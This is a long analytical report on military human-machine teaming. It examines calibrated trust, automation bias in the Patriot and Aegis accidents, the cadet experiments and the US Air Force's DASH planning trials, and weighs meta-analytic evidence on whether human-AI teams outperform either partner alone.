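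The evidence on changing roles is weaker. Collins Aerospace says the software it made for the four-hour Vengeance flight adapts to a pilot's working style and lets people manage "autonomous teammates" (Oxford, 2026, *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*). This is a manufacturer's claim, and a machine can adapt to someone's style without exchanging tasks with them. In the F-22 trial, the pilot gave the orders and the drone carried them out. Maven's language model may generate and rank targets quickly, but its role is fixed.

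Armed forces may want to keep AI systems in fixed roles. Berretta and colleagues imagine an AI that can support a person, take over, or set limits on what the person does. Rickli and colleagues insist that people should retain control of the relationship, and a commander who agrees will not let software reassign the staff's work. Even a system with fully mature technology could then stay short of the teammate end of the scale because of a sensible decision about command. Human military teams do not always exchange roles either. Members of a gun crew may keep the same posts throughout an action, and few people would deny that they are a team.

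Shared mental models remain the hardest condition to establish. A language model can write a convincing summary of a commander's intentions, but that does not prove it will act on them when the plan breaks down. A better test would pause an exercise at an unexpected moment, ask the person and the machine each to predict what the other will do next, and compare their answers with what happens. The test would need many repetitions, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

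The 2024 verdict therefore still holds for the military systems described in public, but the reason has changed. Machines can now talk through a problem, but evidence is lacking that they and their users can predict each other. In some cases, commanders have also not decided to let people and machines pass tasks to each other.

### What the label changes

Officials still use the word "teaming" loosely. The US Air Force Chief of Staff called the F-22 flight an example of "crewed-uncrewed teaming", ExecutiveGov reports. The service also used the term for a 2025 series of experiments with AI for managing battles, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). The term now covers both an aircraft that flies itself and software that advises an officer. Many senior American commanders predict that mastering teaming will bring an essential advantage, according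 to *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024).

For a buyer, a collaborator and a teammate differ partly in risk. Rickli and colleagues thought that armed forces could achieve collaboration with the technology of early 2024, but that true teaming would require basic research, cost more and be more likely to fail. A ministry that orders a "teammate" may pay for research it doesn't need, or it may receive a collaborator and staff its units as though the machine could take over when the operator is overloaded.

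*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) describes the same problem with the word "autonomous". If planners believe a system is autonomous when it depends on remote control, they will expect it to keep working after an enemy jams the link. If they believe a system is remotely operated when it can select targets itself, they will underestimate what it might do on its own. The reasoning is sound, but both cases are hypothetical. The paper does not identify a purchase or an operation that went wrong because of a label, so the size of the problem is unknown.

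They propose that acquisition documents describe a system function by function, stating which functions are automatic, remotely controlled or autonomous. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about debates that criticise "AI" in general, although the term covers many kinds of system. A function-by-function description would be more useful to a buyer than a position on the continuum. For the Fury, it would state that software handles navigation and obstacle avoidance and that a person sets the tasks, and it would specify what the aircraft does if it loses contact with that person.

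## How much should people trust the machine?

People should trust a machine only as far as it can do its task in the conditions they face. The policy reviews call this calibrated trust. Rickli and colleagues warn against too much trust as well as too little, because operators who rely on a machine where it is unsuitable give up control they should keep. Armed forces, however, often talk about building trust as though more were always better.

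Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. One person can make both mistakes with the same machine. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites research in which people had high expectations of intelligent software at first and then, after it made an error, judged it less reliable than it was.

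### Why more trust is not the goal

Suppose software helps a soldier tell enemy vehicles from friendly ones. The software is right 90 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent of the time in smoke. The soldier is right 75 per cent of the time in both, and the two conditions are equally common.

| What the soldier does | Right in clear air | Right in smoke | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
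| Always follows the machine | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follows the machine | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 82.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Follows it only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Follows it only in smoke | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

The soldier and the machine are each right 75 per cent of the time, so simply raising the soldier's trust from "never" to "half the time" to "always" does not change overall accuracy. Accuracy improves only if the soldier knows when to follow the machine, and a soldier who gets this backwards does worse than one who ignores it. A single accuracy figure for the machine would not help the soldier decide, because it is the same as the soldier's own.

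The soldier has to recognise the conditions to get the full gain. A soldier who confuses clear air and smoke one time in five would be right 79.5 per cent of the time. The gain also shrinks when one condition is rare. If there is smoke on only one occasion in ten, a soldier who always follows the machine would be right 87 per cent of the time, and one with calibrated trust 88.5 per cent. That difference of 1.5 percentage points may not justify much extra training.

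The example counts all mistakes as equally bad, but in war some are worse than others. An air-defence crew that ignores a correct warning may let a missile through, while a crew that believes a false one may kill its own side's pilots. How readily a crew should follow the machine therefore depends on both how often it is right and which mistake would be worse.

Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, similarly said in July 2026 that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but that the service has to be confident of this first, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). He wanted the machine to start out better than a person at their best. He also described riding in an F-16 that AI was flying in a mock fight against an experienced pilot. The AI flew as well as the pilot and reliably pulled up at the minimum altitude. Kendall concluded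 that it matched the best pilots "at this at least", but flying a manoeuvre well is no evidence that AI can tell an enemy from a civilian.

### Where a person's trust comes from

Konaev and colleagues distinguish between dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to rely on machines, which varies with age, personality and culture. They cite a global survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. But Americans had the most positive views in another study, which measured negative attitudes toward robots. National comparisons seem to depend heavily on which machine the researchers ask about.

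The same survey found that younger people trust AI more than older people do. If the difference is generational, armed forces will become more trusting as today's recruits are promoted. If people grow warier as they age, junior operators will continue to trust AI more than their commanders do.

Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. An operator who questions a recommendation on a quiet day may accept it when busy with other tasks. Konaev and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to over-trust machines in emergencies and while multitasking, so combat is likely to make over-trust worse.

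Learned trust comes from experience, including training, but experience can also make people complacent. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which an automated alert warned 25 pilots of an engine fire although every other engine reading was normal. All 25 shut the engine down. They also missed 55 per cent of the failures that triggered no alert, such as a wrongly loaded altitude, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to detect failures.

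People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong instruction, as the pilots did with the engine, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The 100 per cent rate of commission errors may be less serious than it looks, because shutting down an engine that might be on fire is a defensible precaution, but the missed data are harder to excuse.

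Training can make operators more watchful by showing them how often a system fails, or less watchful by making the system so familiar that they stop checking it. The effect probably depends on whether trainees see the machine fail, because operators who practise only with correct alerts learn to assume that alerts are correct.

### Three ways to measure trust

Surveys that ask people how much they trust a machine are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but the answers may not match what people do. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, yet the public followed incorrect AI advice more than twice as often as the cadets did.

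The two groups also differed in ways that the average did not show. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and also more likely to worry about its dangers. More members of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. Adding such answers together can give two groups nearly the same score even when their opinions differ.

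Researchers can instead watch behaviour, such as whether a person takes the machine's advice. This is closer to what commanders care about, but the reason for the behaviour often remains unclear. An analyst who sticks with their first answer may distrust the software or just be sure of the answer. An analyst who accepts the advice may trust it, be too busy to check it, or have orders to use it.

Other studies record bodily signals. Electrodes on the scalp can track changes in anxiety, excitability and vigilance, and software can classify facial expressions. These methods do not rely on people describing their own feelings, but the emotion or alertness they detect may have causes other than trust. For example, a soldier under fire in a robotic vehicle would be anxious however well the vehicle drove.

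Konaev and colleagues describe a US Army laboratory study that sorted people into four groups, using factors including personality and initial views of automation, and analysed their faces during autonomous-driving scenarios. The groups responded differently, and the researchers concluded that a single measure of calibration might not suit everyone.

None of these methods measures calibration by itself. Researchers can't tell whether a trust score of 0.6 is too high or too low unless they know how reliable the machine is in the same conditions. A useful study therefore has to record the person's first answer, the machine's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer.

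### Patriot: trusting the system without question

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides its own missiles to intercept them. In its automatic engagement mode, it fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it.

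In Konaev and colleagues' account of the second shooting, two F/A-18s were returning from a mission over Baghdad on 2 April when Patriot classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire a few seconds later. Neither the order nor the automatic setting would have caused the attack alone.

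Requiring human approval would not necessarily have prevented such an accident. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), another CSET brief, reports that in some of the Patriot incidents of 2003 the system was only in semi-automatic mode. An operator had to approve the engagement and did so even though the software had misidentified the target, so the approval did not provide an independent check.

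The Army had encouraged this reliance. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills and gave crews little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to their confidence. Konaev and colleagues also mention the operators' youth and junior rank, and the fear that Iraq would attack advancing troops with chemical weapons.

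A list of causes is easy to assemble in hindsight, but it does not show how much each cause mattered. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, found a chain of human and machine failures, with faults in the operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Operators with better-calibrated trust might have broken the chain, but the system would still have mistaken aircraft for missiles.

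### Aegis: more human judgement, and another disaster

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships, and it can also fire without human input while a person stands ready to stop it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two systems because the services ran such similar technology so differently. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to each air engagement, and they could identify radar contacts manually even when the automatic functions were on. Its training material warned that the equipment used to recognise friendly aircraft might be faulty.

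Human judgement did not prevent the worst accident, in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET brief, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending toward them. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, the Stark, the year before.

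The West Point study treats the Vincennes as a case in which the crew rejected correct output, which would make it an example of algorithm aversion. The CSET brief says instead that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The remedy depends on which account is right. Sailors who distrust a correct display need evidence that it is reliable, while sailors who misread it under stress need a clearer display or fewer other tasks.

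The Patriot and Aegis accidents happened 15 years apart, and there are too few of them to show which way of running a weapon fails more often. The training manual that the CSET brief quotes to illustrate the Navy's scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes, so it may partly reflect lessons from that disaster. The manual also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if they have no friendly signal from it and little time, so doubt about a machine does not always make people slower to shoot.

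### Three sources of automation bias

The CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues traces automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. It uses the Patriot missile system to show how an organisation builds the bias into guidance and training, and takes its other examples from civilian life.

The brief's example for users is Tesla drivers who expected too much of Autopilot. In the first fatal US crash involving the system, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to hold the wheel. US safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to have played a part. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added stronger alerts through a software update, but drivers could ignore the accompanying instructions. The brief recommends qualification standards that require people to understand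 a system before they use it. An army can enforce such standards on its operators far more easily than a carmaker can on its customers.

The brief compares the technical designs of Airbus and Boeing airliners. Airbus software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override the software. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have failed. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France Airbus disconnected over the Atlantic when ice disrupted its speed readings. Numerous warnings made the situation hard to understand, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Critics worried that pilots who relied on automation had lost some of the skill they needed to fly without it.

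Boeing's failure is a less clear example of over-trust. The company added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down and told pilots little about it. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Because pilots cannot over-trust a function they hardly know exists, the crashes better support the brief's wider point that people who work with a machine have to learn of any change in what it does.

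The three sources also overlap. A Tesla driver's false belief may come from the company's marketing, and a Patriot operator's habits came from the Army. The framework is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for assigning causes. A force that blames an operator for following a bad recommendation should also ask what the display showed and what the unit had rewarded in training.

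### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how often people make the same mistake without serious consequences. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure this in a 2022 survey experiment, published in 2024. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In China and Russia, it included only urban adults.

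Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the image hidden. They then received a second opinion, which they could accept or ignore. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

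In their later West Point study, Kahn and colleagues summarise the result as a link between automation bias and knowledge of AI that resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overestimate what they know. People with a little familiarity with AI tended to over-rely on it more, while those with greater familiarity tended to show better judgement. But only 25 of the 9,000 people correctly answered the questions about how AI works, so the results provide little evidence about experts. Participants were also more willing to change their answer when the adviser was an AI described as thoroughly tested.

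For the West Point study, 236 cadets did the same task in May 2025. They were taking a compulsory international relations course, and 45 per cent of those invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures seem to include trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could make this error. In an analysis limited to wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI, the estimated rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.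 On both measures, the cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between any of the advisers. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibration by the cadets. But the researchers had set the accuracy at random, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is sensible when the claim is true but would mislead them if a manufacturer exaggerated.

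### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

The study's other main result is less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. If true, this would suggest that military education helps people resist bad advice but not accept good advice.

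The problem is that the study counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Someone whose correct first answer the AI confirmed had no reason to change it, but was apparently counted as rejecting correct advice. The totals support this reading. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258, and the study records 229 rejections of correct advice. For all of these to be genuine, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in almost nine out of ten of those trials, yet in practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time. The real rate of aversion was probably much lower than reported, but the published totals do not show what it was.

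The finding on automation bias does not have this flaw, since a person who switches to a wrong answer has followed bad advice. But it does not prove that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The academy selects its students, and cadets may have taken a military task more seriously. The cadets are Americans who took the survey in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and took it in 2022, when AI tools were much less familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two surveys are still comparable, because the aircraft task did not change and the average person probably still knows little about AI. They say that finding the cause was beyond the scope of the study.

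Skill is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, the public was right only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap remains after adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

### What a survey task cannot show about combat

The experiment isolated the effect of a description well because it randomly assigned participants to advisers. But it left out most of what shaped the Patriot shootings. Participants were not in danger, had not been awake for two days, and could not kill anyone with a wrong answer. They also worked alone, whereas a Patriot crew had to consider commanders, standing guidance and other batteries. An officer may follow a machine because the unit's procedures require it, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design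 does not capture such pressure from above.

The task also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants always answered before they received advice, so the task could not show whether people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Answering first may also have protected them from following wrong advice, since they had already formed a view. Staff officers who open a ranked list of targets see the software's ranking first. A better test for them would vary whether they examine the evidence before or after they see the list.

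Ten short rounds are also too few and too short to show much about learned trust. Complacency develops over months of using a machine that is nearly always right, but the AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that improves from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy will make fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of the rest.

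The cadets' result is still evidence that automation bias varies between groups and that future officers will not necessarily accept whatever a computer recommends. The next step would be to repeat the task with serving operators, the systems they use, and errors as rare as those they would meet on duty.

### How much research has the Pentagon done on trust?

Konaev and colleagues searched the public 2020 budget documents of the US Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for the word "trust". It appeared in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 per cent) and in 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4 per cent).

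The count depends on whether projects mention trust, so it may miss research on reliability, transparency or explainability that helps operators judge a machine. Konaev and colleagues point this out in a footnote but still consider the gap real, because a project can make a machine more reliable without studying whether its users know how reliable it is. The count is also old, and budgets since 2020 may look different. But Kahn and colleagues described their West Point results, published in May 2026, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Even if they overlooked earlier work, this research started late, given that armed forces have used highly automated air defences since the 1980s.

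### Trust in AI agents in 2026

By September 2026 the US Air Force faced the question again with AI agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Comfort is a poor target, though, because people can be comfortable with a system that is about to fail.

Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys equipment for the service, has adopted an AI strategy and a plan dated 1 September that call for trustworthiness metrics for data and AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. These metrics could help airmen judge how much a model deserves their trust, but they would not measure how much airmen actually rely on it.

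The strategy calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 directs executive departments to use that term in official documents. The name may encourage the inflated expectations that lead first to over-reliance and then to disappointment. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by repeating the aircraft experiment with the new label.

*‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that company executives at an Air Force conference that month stressed urgency. One of them, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons that destroy drones, said that airmen need to trust such a system when they have only seconds to respond. He envisaged people starting in the loop and eventually moving outside it. His company has an interest in that outcome, but he is right about how little time there is. An operator with a few seconds cannot weigh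 up a machine's record, so the service has to decide beforehand when the crew should rely on it.

*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall considers simulations and exercises key to building operators' trust in uncrewed wingmen. At a July event, Kendall also proposed using simulators to record what operators decide and whether their interventions were necessary. These records would be more useful than a survey because an instructor could compare each intervention with what the machine would have done without it.

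Army Cyber Command has come closest to a working procedure for calibration. Since April it has been building a workforce of AI agents for tasks such as network analysis. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the command monitors the agents' performance, retrains them when necessary and gradually lets them do more on their own (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). For now, a person remains in the loop for all the agents' work, and human staff check it daily.

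This ties the agents' freedom on each task to their record on that task, which is much better than a general decision to trust them. Its weak point is that it relies on staff to check the agents' work. If the agents get better, the staff will find fewer mistakes and have less reason to look closely, so a fall in reported errors could mean either that the agents have improved or that people have stopped noticing. The command could tell which by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the staff catch.

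## Do human-machine teams perform better than people or machines alone?

In laboratory experiments, people who work with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the two working alone. There is less evidence from military settings. The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of trials since 2025, and it has published scores for people and for software, but not for people using the software.

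Most policy reviews expect more from teaming than this, because they assume that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. Ryseff, an analyst at RAND, gives the example of an AI that finds a battalion of enemy vehicles in imagery without understanding why their commander put them there. Ryseff argues that a team outperforms both of its members when their strengths combine well, but warns that people's instincts about working with AI often lead to teams that do worse than the AI alone.

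### What a team has to beat

Complementarity means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. The soldier who followed target-recognition software only in clear air achieved this. Together they were right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for either the soldier or the software alone.

An easier test is whether the team outperforms the person alone (T > H). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "human augmentation" and uses "human-AI synergy" for complementarity. If a person scores 60, a machine 90 and the two together 80, the team shows augmentation but not synergy, because it outperforms the person but not the machine.

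If law or ethics requires a person to decide, the easier test is the right one, because the only choice left is whether to give that person the software. Even then, the ten points are lost because a person is involved. Ryseff fears that such losses would force the Pentagon to choose between letting AI act without oversight and giving up an advantage to adversaries with fewer scruples.

An average score can understate a person's contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where AI is more accurate overall. An officer who wrongly rejects several good targets but stops one strike on a hospital would lower the team's accuracy, but might still be its most valuable member.

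### How a worse detector can make a better team

Ryseff uses software that detects improvised bombs as an example of complementarity. The easiest model to train would recognise badly hidden bombs, which soldiers often spot anyway. A model that analyses several types of sensor data to find well-hidden bombs might detect far fewer in total and still be more useful.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a soldier searching a route with 100 bombs finds 80 without help.

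| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs the model finds alone | 90 | 30 |
| Of these, bombs the soldier also finds | 78 | 12 |
| Of these, bombs the soldier misses | 12 | 18 |
| Bombs the soldier and the model find together | 92 | 98 |

The team finds the soldier's 80 bombs plus any that the model finds and the soldier misses. Model B is far worse alone, but it finds 18 of the 20 bombs the soldier misses. A buyer who compared only the models' detection rates would choose Model A, and the team would miss eight bombs instead of two. Ryseff therefore wants the Pentagon to judge models by the skills the whole team needs.

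The table is based on three assumptions: neither model raises false alarms, the soldier accepts every correct alert, and the soldier searches as carefully with the model as without it. Any of these could be wrong in practice.

If the soldier accepts only three-quarters of the alerts about bombs the soldier had missed, the team with Model A finds 89, one fewer than the model finds alone. The team with Model B finds 93 or 94, still well above the 80 that the soldier finds alone. People can also reject a machine altogether. In DARPA tests some years ago, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

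The opposite mistake, automation bias, could also cancel the gain. With Model B, 68 of the 100 bombs are ones that only the soldier finds. If the soldier comes to rely on the model and misses a quarter of those, the team finds 81 bombs, barely more than the soldier found alone. With false alarms, the soldier would also have to decide which alerts to believe and would sometimes dismiss a real one.

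### The US Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force tests human-machine teams in trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies build or adapt tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and the organisers compare the results with those of people using traditional methods. After the first trial in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

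In the second trial that summer, the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as fast. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. A reviewer could easily miss such a mistake, and would need some expertise to correct it.

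The official release, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive and put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the human crews' plans were often flawed as well. The release also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. If that rate applied to 300 options, 90 would be faulty and somebody would have to find them. The time taken to generate a plan is therefore a poor guide to how soon a commander can safely use it.

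The third trial, DASH 3, took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and an Air Force software team. They planned airstrikes, moved aircraft away from a damaged base and faced less familiar problems, such as protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift. According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best system scored 97 per cent.

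#### Who judged the plans?

*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. The public accounts do not identify the assessors, explain how they decided that a plan was viable, or state whether they knew which plans came from software. Blind scoring would have been a useful safeguard because the Air Force was sponsoring the tools' development. Neither account compares the quality of the plans judged viable, some of which may have been mediocre.

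#### Did the best machine face average people?

The 97 per cent figure is for a single tool, whereas the 48 per cent figure appears to cover the human participants in general. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the best human crew's. Picking the best of several tools after the trial can also overstate its advantage, because some of its lead may be luck.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told Breaking Defense that the winning tool's developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. The people received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents, but often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The 97 per cent therefore reflects human preparation as well as the software's ability.

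Ohlund acknowledged that the people were at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations much better than the space, naval and electronic problems in the scenario. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The trial is therefore a poor measure of what experienced planners can do in their own field, but it is more relevant to a war in which staff face problems they weren't trained for.

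Another limitation was that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The results are therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed mistakes like sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

#### Does any figure measure the team?

The 48 per cent figure measures people's plans and the 97 per cent figure measures a machine's recommendations, so neither shows how well the two perform together. The nearest thing to evidence about the team is a comment from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who told DVIDS that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If operators improved those outputs, the finished plans may have been better than what people or the machine produced alone, but the Air Force has published no score for them.

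Adding a human check to the best tool can lower its score. Suppose the tool produces 100 plans, of which 97 are viable. A reviewing officer catches two of the three bad plans but also rejects five good ones. The officer then writes seven replacements, of which about three are viable if the officer does as well as the people in DASH 3. The team ends with about 95 viable plans, two fewer than the software alone. The review would still be worthwhile if the two bad plans it caught would have killed friendly troops, but the percentage of viable plans doesn't measure how much harm a bad plan would do.

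Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. After a larger Air Force trial in May 2026, he told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operators' workload at a DASH event that ended in September, but gives no scores for the plans. The workload data would help show whether the tools relieve overloaded staff.

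### What laboratory experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They combined the results in a meta-analysis. Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary.

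On this scale, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, which counts as augmentation. They did not achieve complementarity, because they scored 0.23 lower than people or machines alone, whichever did better.

In a second review, published in *AutoAnalysis* on 26 October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

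| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the last comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The shortfall looks larger in the newer review, but the intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. When a person and a machine are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, and researchers compare the team with whichever did. This bias probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

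Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 review include a score for AI alone, so most of the research cannot show whether a team outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. The Air Force's published figures include the machine's score but not the team's.

#### Choosing and creating

The 2024 review found that combinations did clearly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks, relative to the better party. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combinations scored 0.27 below the better party. In creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it. That gain is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48 and it comes from only 34 of the 370 results. The evidence for a difference between the two task types is stronger than the evidence that combinations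 outperform the better party in creation tasks.

Military work includes both decision and creation tasks. Deciding whether an aircraft is hostile and choosing a weapon from a list are decision tasks, while drafting a plan is closer to creation. If the pattern holds in military work, complementarity is more likely when a staff officer develops a plan with a language model than when an air-defence operator responds to an alert.

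The 2026 review gives this idea less support. Division of labour, in which people and AI handle different parts of the task, is the only feature it links to better results than the stronger of the two achieves alone.

#### Who is better alone?

In the 2024 review, the relative ability of people and AI affected team performance more than the type of task did. Teams outperformed both people and AI working alone when people were the better of the two (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (an effect size of -0.54).

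In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people got the same type of advice on different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The last column below, calculated from the scores on these tasks, shows how often the person, the machine or both would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
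|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The team came close to the most it could achieve on birds, but did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews. In the bomb example the soldier only had to accept correct alerts, but here the participants had to choose between two conflicting answers without knowing which was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. The team probably couldn't have reached the full 88 per cent on hotel reviews anyway, because a person who is right 55 per cent of the time may often be guessing.

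In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Armed forces usually propose this arrangement for decision-support software. If AI continues to improve, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks this arrangement has tended to be less accurate than the AI alone.

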